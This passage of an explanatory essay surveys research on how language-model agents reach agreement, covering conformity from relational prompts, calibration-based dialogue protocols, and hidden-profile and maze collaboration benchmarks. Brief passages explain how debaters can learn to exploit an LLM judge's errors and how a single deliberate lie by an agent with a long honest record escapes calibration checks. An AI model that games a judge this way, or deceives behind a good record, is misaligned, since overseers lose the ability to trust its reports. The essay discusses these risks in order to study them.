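If conformity drives agreement, making models more agreeable should produce more consensus without making each consensus more reliable. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) changed only what the prompt said about the relationships between three models. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B answered 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, then revised their answers twice after reading each other's responses. The largest reported effect on consensus came from statements about how the models respond to each other's opinions and proposals. The table covers questions on which the models initially disagreed.

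| Outcome | All relationships negative | All relationships positive |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| Share of consensuses that were correct | 66.9% | 58.4% |
| Correct consensus | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Wrong consensus | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| No consensus | 66.2% | 23.1% |

Positive relationships between the models doubled how often they reached a correct consensus but nearly tripled how often they reached a wrong one. Only about half of the additional agreements were correct. The comparison is approximate because the relationships also affected the models' first answers, and therefore which questions they disagreed about.

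Positive relationships did not make the models noticeably more likely to overturn a majority. When two of the three models were wrong at first, all three ended on the right answer in 4.4% of cases with negative relationships and 4.8% with positive ones. When two were right at first, all three ended on a wrong answer in 2.8% and 1.9% of cases, respectively. The extra wrong agreements must have come mainly from groups that started with a wrong majority or three different answers.

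These relationships gave the models no information about the exam questions. They weren't evidence of the models' reliability either, because the experimenters assigned them without regard to it. Telling a model how to respond to its colleagues' proposals is also close to telling it to go along with them, so part of the effect may come from models following the prompt.

Negative relationships are a poor baseline because they can stop models from accepting valid corrections. This team was more accurate with positive relationships than with negative ones in every comparison. But across two teams, two exam sets and three kinds of relationship, positive wording did worse than not mentioning relationships in 10 of 12 comparisons. Even calling the relationships neutral lowered both accuracy and consensus in all 12.

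### Averaging and its limits

The simplest models of conformity, such as DeGroot's, average agents' opinions. If two agents start at 60% and 80%, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, they are at 65% and 75% after one step and eventually meet at 70%. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a pull back towards each agent's first opinion. If the first opinion gets a fifth of the weight at every step, the same agents are at 64% and 76% after one step and settle near 67% and 73%, so they never agree.

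In both models, an opinion has the same effect whatever evidence lies behind it, and nobody's opinion can leave the range of the group's initial opinions. Neither is true of Bayesian dialogue. The agents with independent evidence who began at 70% and 80% moved to about 90%, and with ticket 4, initial opinions of 1/3 and 1/2 led to certainty.

Language models that deliberate in a group can also move outside the range of their starting answers. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and revise their probabilities over five rounds, with each copy reading only one neighbour's answer. In 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose ten or more percentage points above the highest probability any copy had given it at the start. In one run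 it rose from 60% to 93%. Qwen3-32B met the same ten-point threshold in 23% of runs, and gpt-oss-20b in 27%.

Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a fixed belief towards which each copy is pulled in every round, whatever its neighbour says. Suppose a copy and its neighbour are both at 60%, the copy's anchor is 95%, and the pull covers a third of the distance. Averaging would leave the copy at 60%, but the anchor moves it to about 72%. For Llama, the anchor model predicted new runs much better than averaging did. It did about as well as averaging for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

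Averaging alone therefore cannot account for the Llama runs, but this does not show that the copies were Bayesian. They had all read the same symptoms and had no private evidence to share. The rise may come from thinking again, as it did for Shu's judges, but the experiment could not test this because no copies revised their answers alone. Chance also contributes, because the comparison is between the highest of fifteen later probabilities and the highest of only three initial ones. Llama moved the most and was right the least often, in 43% of runs compared with 57% for each of the others.

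### Agreement in words only

Models can also express agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 survey questions about politics and society, which have no correct answer. At each turn, a model replied to one message, indicated how much it agreed with that message, and restated its own answer.

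Depending on the group, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. But in two-member debates, they changed their answers in only about 5% of turns. Between 92% and 97% of final answers were the same as the first ones.

When models did concede, they usually changed their answers. After a peer pushed back and a model reported strong agreement, the answer changed every time in groups of identical models and 55% of the time in mixed groups, though each figure is based on at most 20 turns.

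Qian also compared a peer's message with neutral filler of about the same length. When Qwen3.8-27B held its position after pushback, it rated that position 6.7 out of 7 if it had read the filler and 5.8 if it had read the peer's argument. Another model, Inkling, barely moved, from 7.0 to 6.8. Qwen's lower rating shows that it responded to the message's content and not just its length. But the filler took no side, so Qwen could have been responding to the argument or merely to being opposed.

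Another result suggests that models give weight to their own past statements. Qwen gave the option it would choose a probability of 46% before answering a question and 93% afterwards. A Bayesian would not change her probabilities after stating her own answer, because she would learn nothing new from it. However, Qian obtained these probabilities by making the model answer immediately, without reasoning, whereas its stated answer came with written reasons. The stated answer may therefore have given the model the result of reasoning that it could not repeat when made to answer immediately.

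Finally, Qian secretly told one model in each mixed pair to oppose whatever the other said. The share of replies in which the other model mostly disagreed rose from 26% to 76%, but the share in which it changed its answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. Qian suggests that new considerations are rare when all the debaters start from the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree.

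## Agreement between reasoners that are only calibrated

People and language models do not update like ideal Bayesians, but the proofs about dialogue require only a small part of ideal Bayesian behavior. Recent work states that part as a condition that anyone can check against a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor working with a predictive model. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The doctor and the model have no common prior, and the doctor could not compute an exact posterior anyway. The goal is still for them to exchange forecasts until they agree on one that is better than either had at the start.

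### From calibration to conversation calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Of all the patients a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of recovery, 70% recover. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If half of all patients recover, a forecaster who says 50% for every patient is calibrated.

One agent's forecasts are cross-calibrated with another's if they are also right on average within each group of cases that received the same pair of forecasts. In the 400 cases below, both agents are calibrated but neither is cross-calibrated with the other.

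| Agent 1's forecast | Agent 2's forecast | Cases | Event happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 30% | 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 70% | 40% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Agent 1 said 70% in 200 cases, and the event happened in 140 of them. Agent 2 said 60% in 200 cases, and the event happened in 120 of them. But in the cases when agent 1 said 70% and agent 2 said 60%, the event happened 80% of the time, so both forecasts were too low.

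Conversation calibration applies the same test to a dialogue. As Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) define it in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, the first forecast must be calibrated, and each later one must be cross-calibrated with the forecast just before it:

P(event given that the current forecast is v and the previous one was u) = v.

If agent 1 speaks first, agent 2 can meet this condition by answering 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the row of the table.

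The condition does not require the speaker's forecasts to be right on average given the earlier conversation and everything she has observed. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets that stronger requirement, so she also meets the condition, whatever her partner does. Agents who are not Bayesians can meet the condition by learning from outcomes, even if they have never had a common prior. In practice, they sort their partner's forecasts into narrow bands and tolerate small errors.

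### Why disagreement reduces error

Take all the cases in which agent 1 said u and agent 2 replied v. If agent 2 is conversation-calibrated, the event happened in a fraction v of them. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Within this group,

average of (Y − u)² = average of (Y − v)² + (u − v)².

Agent 2's reply therefore has a lower squared error than agent 1's forecast, by the square of the gap between them. In the table, agent 1's mean squared error is 0.21. The correct replies always differ from agent 1's forecasts by ten percentage points, and their mean squared error is 0.20, or 0.1² lower.

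Suppose the agents still differ by more than ε in more than a fraction δ of cases after some reply. Then that reply has lowered the mean squared error over all cases by more than δε². Since the error lies between 0 and 1, this can happen in at most 1/(δε²) rounds, the same bound Aaronson found for Bayesians.

The two arguments are closely related because, for calibrated forecasts, the mean squared error equals the event's overall frequency minus the mean square of the forecasts. The error therefore falls as the mean square, which Aaronson tracked, rises. But Aaronson's δ is the probability of failure under a common prior, while δ here is a share of actual cases, which may arrive in any order, even one an adversary chooses.

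Collina and colleagues also recover a result about a single conversation between two Bayesians. They imagine the pair holding a long series of conversations about cases drawn independently from their common prior. Most of these conversations must be short, and their lengths all have the same distribution, so the first is probably short too. The bound on its length is three times the one above.

### Turning a predictor into a dialogue partner

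An ordinary predictive model takes data about a case and returns one forecast, but it cannot respond to a doctor who disagrees. Collina and colleagues give a procedure that lets the model respond, without retraining it or looking inside it.

The conversation starts with the model's own forecast. For each later round, the program keeps a separate record for every band of the doctor's last forecast. If the doctor says 62% in round 2, for example, the program looks up what happened in earlier cases where the doctor's second-round forecast was in the same band. A simple algorithm uses those outcomes to choose the next forecast, and the program updates the record once the current case's outcome is known. The resulting forecasts are approximately conversation-calibrated whatever the doctor does.

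After the first round, however, the program no longer uses the model's data about the patient. Suppose agent 1 in the table is a converted model, and agent 2 is a doctor who ignores the model and keeps saying 40% or 60%. They must agree to within five percentage points. When the doctor says 60%, the program's records show that the event happened in 120 of 200 such cases, so the program also predicts 60% and the conversation ends. The mean squared error is now 0.24, worse than the model's original 0.21.

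This is consistent with the theorem because the doctor is not conversation-calibrated. If she had combined the model's forecast with her own evidence, she would have said 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and her numbers would have matched the program's records. When both partners are conversation-calibrated, the agreed forecasts are on average at least as accurate as either partner's first forecast, and longer conversations guarantee larger gains in accuracy.

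Building up the records can take a very large number of cases. The procedure ensures agreement within 2/(δε²) rounds once the number of cases is of the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³). Ignoring the constant factor in the number of cases, this means 128 rounds and about 260,000 cases when ε and δ are both 1/4, and 2,000 rounds and a billion cases when both are 0.1. These figures are for the worst possible sequence of cases, so far fewer may be enough for ordinary data.

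### Several outcomes and choices of action

A doctor may need probabilities for several diagnoses. With d possible outcomes, Collina and colleagues require each outcome's probability to be conversation-calibrated separately. The total squared error can then be as high as d, so the maximum number of rounds is d times as large. Requiring calibration for every combination of probabilities would be much harder, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with d.

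The partners can also keep their forecasts private and state only which treatment they would choose. Both must know how good each treatment would be under each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. They agree when each considers the other's choice to be within ε of the best one. Their forecasts must be right on average for each pair of current and previous choices.

Progress is now measured by average benefit instead of squared error. If the doctor's forecasts imply that her treatment is better than the model's by more than ε, and those forecasts are right on average, then switching to her treatment raises the average benefit by more than ε. This gain is larger than the ε² that a disagreement about probabilities guarantees. The limit is therefore only about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 101 when both tolerances are 0.1. It does not depend on the number of outcomes, although the number of cases needed still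 does.

Agreeing on an action may leave more evidence unused than agreeing on a probability. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three bits, b1, b2 and b3, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Agent 1 sees b1 and b3, agent 2 sees b2, and the probability of the event is

1/2 + 0.20 b1 + 0.15 b1b2 + 0.10 b1b2b3.

If the agents state probabilities, agent 1 first states 70% or 30%, which reveals b1. Agent 2 then adds or subtracts 15 points, which reveals b2, and agent 1 adds or subtracts the last 10 points. They reach the pooled-information posterior in three messages.

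If the agents state only whether the event is more likely than not, agent 1's answer depends on b1 alone. Agent 2 always repeats it because her 15 points cannot outweigh his 20, so he never learns b2. Their shared answer is the wrong choice given all three bits whenever b2 is −1 and b3 is +1, which happens a quarter of the time.

### When agreement uses both parties' evidence

Conversation calibration does not rule out a false consensus, even when the agents state probabilities. For example, the agents who want to know whether two fair coins landed differently are perfectly conversation-calibrated when they repeat 1/2 forever.

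In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore require more of each agent. Each agent has a class of forecasting rules that use its own evidence, such as all linear functions of its measurements (with a limit on the functions' size). Within every group of cases with the same current and previous forecasts, no rule in the speaker's class may do better than the speaker's forecast. They call this condition "no conversation swap regret". If the class includes constant forecasts, the condition implies conversation calibration.

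The converted model that agreed with the doctor on 60% fails this test. In half of those cases, its own evidence had pointed to 30%, and the event happened 40% of the time. In the other half, its evidence had pointed to 70%, and the event happened 80% of the time. A rule using that evidence would have been more accurate than forecasting 60% every time, so the model must change its forecast.

The guarantee also needs a connection between what each party could learn alone and what they could learn together. As a benchmark, Collina and colleagues choose a third class, of joint rules that use both parties' evidence. Under their weak-learning condition, whenever a joint rule beats the best constant forecast on a distribution of cases, some rule using only one party's evidence also beats that forecast on the same distribution, though perhaps by less.

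Suppose the condition holds and the parties agree. If a joint rule could improve on their forecast in the cases where they agreed on 60%, one party's own rule could too, and that party would have failed the test. So no joint rule can do better within any group of cases that share an agreed forecast. With enough cases and rounds, the final forecasts have a mean squared error about as low as the best joint rule's, although neither party has seen the other's evidence.

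Linear rules satisfy the condition because a joint linear rule is the sum of one rule for each party, and if the sum is correlated with the outcome, at least one of the parts must be too. Additive securities pool traders' information for much the same reason. But the improvement from one party's rule may be only about the square of the improvement from the joint rule, so a small flaw in each agent's learning can allow a much larger loss. The two-coin question fails the condition if the joint class includes the rule "the coins differ", because that rule is always right while neither coin alone predicts better than a constant.

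Frongillo and colleagues used informational substitutes, a condition that restricts how the evidence is distributed and guarantees accuracy close to that of the pooled-information posterior. The weak-learning condition of Collina and colleagues allows any distribution but restricts the rules, and it guarantees only that accuracy will match that of the best rule in the benchmark class. Collina and colleagues prove that their condition is strictly weaker than informational substitutes when the rules are the ideal forecasts themselves.

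An example with a faulty thermometer shows the difference. As in the earlier example with two thermometers, agent 2 gives equal weight to her reading of 24 degrees and the prior mean of 20, and estimates 22. Agent 1 has no thermometer but knows the error in agent 2's reading. With no other evidence about the temperature, he estimates 20. The error is useful only in combination with the reading, so the two pieces of evidence are not substitutes. But the temperature is the reading minus the error, which is a linear function of both. When agent 1 hears "22", he infers the reading of 24, subtracts the error of 3 degrees, and answers 21, the exact temperature.

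The example also shows why the agents must respond to each other. No formula that combines their first estimates, 20 and 22, could give the answer, since agent 1 would have said 20 whatever the error. Collina and colleagues prove the same point with another example.

For Bayesians, the result means that under any common prior, including one that creates exact ties, the agreed forecast is at least as accurate as the best linear function of the combined evidence. In the two-coin example, this guarantee is trivial because the best linear forecast is 1/2.

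### Networks in which nobody answers back

In many systems, forecasts travel in only one direction. Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, study a network in which each agent sees some of the measurements, along with the forecasts of the agents that report to it. Each agent makes its own forecast from these inputs, using the linear rule with the lowest mean squared error, and passes on only that forecast.

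The error never rises along a path, because each agent could copy the forecast it received. On a long enough path, some agents must therefore have nearly equal errors. Kearns and colleagues show that these agents' forecasts are close to each other and nearly as accurate as the best linear function of all the measurements they saw. The reasoning resembles that for a two-way dialogue, with later agents on the path in place of later rounds.

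The length of the path matters because an early agent may not know what to pass on. In the thermometer example, suppose the agent who knows the error reports first. He passes on 20, and the next agent, who sees the reading, passes on 22. The path needs a third agent who also knows the error to correct the 22 to 21. Adding more agents side by side would not help. If a hundred agents who each know either the error or the reading all report to a centre that has no measurements, the centre receives only 20s and 22s.

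In *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) asked when the last agent matches the best linear rule exactly. If there are at least three measurements and each agent hears from only one other, no finite chain of agents guarantees an exact match for every distribution. If each agent hears from two others, a finite network can guarantee it, even when the network's designer does not know the distribution.

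### What these protocols need

All of these methods need recorded outcomes to learn from, though not the outcome of the case under discussion. In one version of *Collaborative Prediction*, the agents train on past cases with known outcomes and then talk about new ones. Hanson's two astronomers, who disagree about whether the universe is infinite, have no such record. Two language models debating whether a research plan is promising don't have one either, at least until years later.

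*Tractable Agreement Protocols* compares its setting with multi-agent debate, where the judge's verdict corresponds to the outcome. But the debaters become calibrated to the judge's verdicts even when the judge is another language model that makes mistakes. If the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers of a certain kind, well-calibrated debaters will learn to give such answers a 90% chance of acceptance, and their agreement will hide the judge's mistake.

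The agents also need many cases that resemble the one at hand. The theorems hold for any sequence of questions, but they guarantee accuracy only on average. Suppose a legal assistant's first answer is right 90% of the time on routine questions and 50% of the time on novel ones, and it gets equal numbers of each. If it always states 70% confidence, it is calibrated over the whole sequence, but its confidence is too low for every routine question and too high for every novel one. Keeping separate records would solve this if the agents could tell which kind of question they faced, but a truly unusual question has no similar cases on record. Open-ended answers must also first be turned into a fixed list of outcomes or actions, which may omit the best answer.

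Finally, the agents must report honestly, though consistent distortions can be repaired. Shi and colleagues consider agents that are overconfident or that lean towards the previous speaker's forecast. In their three-bit example, agent 2's true posterior after hearing agent 1's forecast of 70% is either 85% or 55%. If she reports the midpoint between her posterior and his forecast, she says 77.5% or 62.5%. In past conversations with known outcomes, the event would have happened 55% of the time when he said 70% and she said 62.5%, so a program can learn to translate her 62.5% back to 55%. Shi and colleagues tested such corrections on language models solving mazes together. The repair fails if the agent gives the same report for both posteriors, and a program cannot learn the correction without known outcomes.

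Deliberate deception is harder to detect. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* assumes, as debate procedures usually do, that the participants act in good faith. If an agent has honestly said 80% in 999 cases and lies by saying 80% in the next one, the observed frequency for that forecast changes by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The agent's record would still look excellent, even if that one case mattered more than all the others.

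## Tests in which each model holds part of the evidence

Several research groups have tested language models in the setting that the agreement theorems describe. They gave each model a different fact, picture or part of a map, so finding the right answer depended on the information the models exchanged.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three requirements. The message format must be able to carry the information the group needs, each agent must pick out the evidence that matters, and the recipient must use it correctly. If two agents have each seen one fair coin and must work out whether the coins match, stating probabilities fails the first requirement because both agents say 1/2 whatever they saw. Agents that write free text avoid this problem but can still leave out the important fact or misread it.

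### Facts that nobody mentions

Social psychologists have used hidden-profile tasks since 1985. In these tasks, every member of a group receives the shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and at least one fact that nobody else has. All the facts together favour the right option.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which also has a driveway. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for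 the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. North Hill is the right choice, but the two facts that rule out the bridge are informational complements held by different agents, as are the two that rule out the tunnel.

Across 15 models, groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents given all the facts answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% in groups and 98% alone with all the facts. People also find such tasks hard. On three of them, discussion raised accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5% in human groups and from 1% to 23% in groups of GPT-4.1. Given all the facts, people scored 60% and GPT-4.1 scored 73%.

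Aumann's agents know each other's partitions, but nobody tells the HiddenBench agents that the others have read something different. An agent that assumes everyone has the same facts has no reason to repeat its own. This explains only part of the failure, though. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their accuracy on the three tasks to 37%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 47%.

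Li and colleagues then tried stronger measures on 18 tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of stating facts and doubts, then a decision | 80% | 73% |
| A program adds all of each agent's facts to its first message | 93% | 98% |

Both models could combine the facts once they were shared, so the main problem was getting agents to mention them. The size of the improvement is less certain, because these 18 tasks may have been unusually hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 17% on them after ordinary discussion, compared with 55% on the full set of 65.

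Asking agents to disagree was a less reliable remedy. One dissenter among four agents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks from 23% to 49%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Larger groups gained less from discussion. It improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though each figure comes from only a few tasks.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 95% when given all the facts but 43% when the agents held different facts and spoke in a fixed order. Their remedy is a program that uses the agents' stated probabilities to choose which agent to ask and what to ask for. If the group is confident but recent messages have added little evidence, the program asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. If messages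 repeat known facts, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.

Average accuracy across 12 models was 83% with a simple set of such rules, compared with 26% for discussion in a fixed order and about 70% for agents who had all the facts but did not talk. These scores may not be directly comparable. The program's scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 tasks, while the scores for ordinary discussion seem to cover all 65. Agents can also tell from the program's requests that some facts may still be missing, but in an ordinary discussion they have to guess this.

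### Two halves of a maze

Agents that do share their evidence must also understand each other's descriptions of it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tests this with six-by-six mazes drawn in text. Two agents each get a map with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents can talk however they like for up to 50 turns, but they must agree on every move. Their score is the share of the distance to the goal that they cover. If the shortest route has eight steps and they stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75.

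Davidson and colleagues compared 32 models under three conditions. When one agent had the complete map, about half of the models solved nearly every maze. When one agent had both half-maps, about a third of the models did clearly worse than with the complete map. When two copies of a model had one half-map each, almost every model did clearly worse than it had alone.

The two copies had the same weights as the single agent and, between them, the same two half-maps, so the further loss came from having to work together. Some of it may be due to the rules, which require a pair to agree on each step but let a single agent propose a whole route and review it once. But either copy could have sent its entire map, only 36 symbols, in its first message. Its partner would then have had both half-maps, which most models could use well when working alone.

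Some pairs failed because they read the same words differently. In one dialogue, a copy of Grok 3 described cells by row and then column, without saying so. Its partner had identical weights but read the numbers as column and then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither copy noticed the mismatch at first. In the agreement theorems, by contrast, the agents know exactly what each announcement means.

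The first message often settled such questions. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, asking for the missing cells and proposing a next step, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant. Together the two models scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Order mattered in the maze because o3 partly imitated its partner's vaguer style when it spoke second, whereas in Polemarchakis's grid order changed what could be inferred from each number.

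Two copies of a weaker model also did better when o3 wrote the first message and they continued without o3. That message could not have given them the solution, since o3 had only half of the maze. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

After adjusting for the models' strength, pairs of copies of the same model had about 40% lower odds of disagreeing than pairs of different models. But most models still scored worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone, so less disagreement did not guarantee a correct route.

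### More turns with the same number of words

If dialogue helps agents find out what their partner needs to know, they should do better when they can respond to each other more often. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fixed limit on text. Each of two players could send up to 128 tokens in total, divided over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Players who choose their messages well should never do worse with more turns, because each can always send its two-turn message in instalments while the other waits.

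The games use private information that is hard to put into a few words. In one, each player sees a different position from the same chess game, and the players must decide which came earlier. A player can still send a very short, useful message by giving the number of pieces on the board, which never rises during a game. Of the five models in the main test, only Gemini 2.5 Pro found this strategy, and it sometimes miscounted.

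In most games, extra turns did not help. On questions about a pair of photographs, one seen by each player, Gemini 2.5 Pro with written reasoning answered 61.5% correctly with two turns and 58.8% with sixteen, a drop that could be due to chance with 1,000 examples per game. Without written reasoning, the same model improved from 53.2% to 59.3%, so reasoning before speaking and extra turns may partly substitute for each other.

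When one player had to describe a picture and the other had to find it in a set, all the models did worse when allowed more turns, mainly because they stopped too early. Given sixteen short turns to identify a photograph, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average, although the instructions told players to continue until they were sure. Ideal Bayesians would also stop early if they expected to learn nothing more, but these players still had useful details to exchange.

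In one game, two players each have a table of people and must find the one person who appears in both. The models' accuracy rose substantially with more turns, but they mostly guessed one person per turn, so more turns gave them more guesses. A program that proposed people at random did better over sixteen turns than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with written reasoning.

Conformity does not seem to explain these failures. In the chess game, Gemini players accepted some wrong proposals from their partners but accepted correct ones far more often, so they were giving weight to their own boards.

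People succeeded 86% to 91% of the time in a similar photograph game, using about 60 words in total per conversation. None of the models did as well, but the conditions differed. The people spoke aloud with no limit on words, chose among more photographs, and never had to consider that none of the photographs might match.

### Why a probability can carry more than an action

Agents can go wrong in many ways in free conversation, so Shi and colleagues asked whether agents would do better with short messages whose meaning is clear. They compared messages that state a probability with messages that state the action that looks best.

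In their three-bit example from the previous section, agent 1 sees b1 and b3, agent 2 sees b2, and the event has probability

1/2 + 0.20 b1 + 0.15 b1b2 + 0.10 b1b2b3.

Suppose b1 and b3 are +1 and b2 is −1. The pooled-information posterior is then 0.50 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 45%, so the best action is to bet against the event. The table shows both kinds of dialogue. Its third column gives the squared distance between the stated probability and the pooled-information posterior, averaged over all eight combinations of bits.

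| Speaker | Probability stated | Mean squared distance | Action stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 70% | 0.0325 | Bet for |
| Agent 2 | 55% | 0.0100 | Bet for |
| Agent 1 | 45% | 0 | Bet for |

As before, each probability reveals another bit, but agent 2's action only repeats agent 1's, so the agents choose the worse action a quarter of the time.

Shi and colleagues prove the same result for any number of bits dealt alternately to the two agents, with a separate positive weight for each successive product of bits. If every possible history leads to a different number, each probability reveals one more product. The mean squared distance from the pooled posterior then falls by the square of that product's weight, reaching zero when the last bit is included. The stated action never changes if the first weight is larger than the second.

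The choice of weights matters. If only the product of all the bits affected the event, both agents would say 1/2 forever, as with the two coins. The agents must also state their numbers precisely. As one option, Shi and colleagues suggest weights that start at 1/4 and halve each time. The value of the tenth product then changes the tenth message by only a tenth of a percentage point, so agents who round to whole percentages would lose that information.

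Bias in the reports can also mislead a listener who takes them at face value. In the three-bit example, suppose agent 1 has said 70% and agent 2's posterior is 85%, but she is underconfident and halves its distance from 50%, reporting 67.5%. Agent 1 knows that an accurate report would be 85% or 55%. If he picks the nearer one, 55%, he gets b2 wrong. Correcting her reports using past outcomes, as described in the previous section, would prevent this mistake.

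### Stated probabilities in the maze

To see whether this works with language models, Shi and colleagues adapted the maze task. The agents chose each move after four rounds of messages, in which they sent each other either a move or their probabilities for the four possible moves. A single wrong move ended the attempt. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each played 30 mazes ten times.

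For three of the models, stated probabilities did no better than moves, and for GPT-4.1-mini they did only slightly better. Shi and colleagues then trained a small neural network on dialogues about 100 other mazes for which they knew the correct moves. The network takes as input the speaker's stated probabilities and the partner's previous message, but not the maze, and outputs corrected probabilities to send instead. The correction brought the reports closer to conversation calibration, and after four rounds each model's mean success rate was at least double its rate with uncorrected probabilities.

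A modest improvement per move may be enough to double the success rate. A route between opposite corners of the maze takes at least ten moves. If agents have an 80% chance of getting each move right, independent of the other moves, they complete about 11% of ten-move mazes. Raising that chance to 86% increases the completion rate to about 22%.

The network could also have learned simply that correct moves are usually down or right. Every route runs from the top left to the bottom right, so 97% of correct moves go in those directions. Shi and colleagues tried a rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule worked about as well as the network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better after several rounds, so at least some of its benefit came from something other than avoiding moves up or left.

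Probabilities can also come from sampling a model's answers repeatedly instead of asking the model to state them. Shi and colleagues sampled ten answers and sent the share that chose each move. GPT-4.1-mini did about as well this way as with corrected probabilities, but GPT-5.4-nano did no better than with its uncorrected stated probabilities. Its samples often agreed strongly on a wrong move.

Sending each agent its partner's full response did not help the two models that Shi and colleagues tested this way, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Success was close to zero, even though GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of the mazes when it has the complete map. This does not show that numbers are generally better than words. Each agent saw only its partner's latest response, while the agents in Davidson and colleagues' test could read the whole conversation. The prompt also included an instruction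 to hurry. In HiddenBench, where a private fact is usually a single sentence, stating the facts in words solved most of the problem.

The theory fits trained agents much better. Shi and colleagues also trained small neural networks on two million examples to predict the next move from half a map and the partner's last message. The networks' success rate rose over four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. On one difficult move, the probability of the correct direction rose from 78% to 86%, 97% and 99.7%. When the researchers distorted the probabilities, the success rate fell from round to round. Correcting the probabilities against known outcomes restored it almost fully.

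The language models stayed far below this level even with corrected messages. They had no training on these mazes, and a correction cannot add information that the original probabilities lacked. They also had to work out from the prompt alone what a partner's probability of 70% implied about cells they could not see, whereas the trained networks had learned this from examples. Models stronger than these four exist in 2026 and may draw that inference better.
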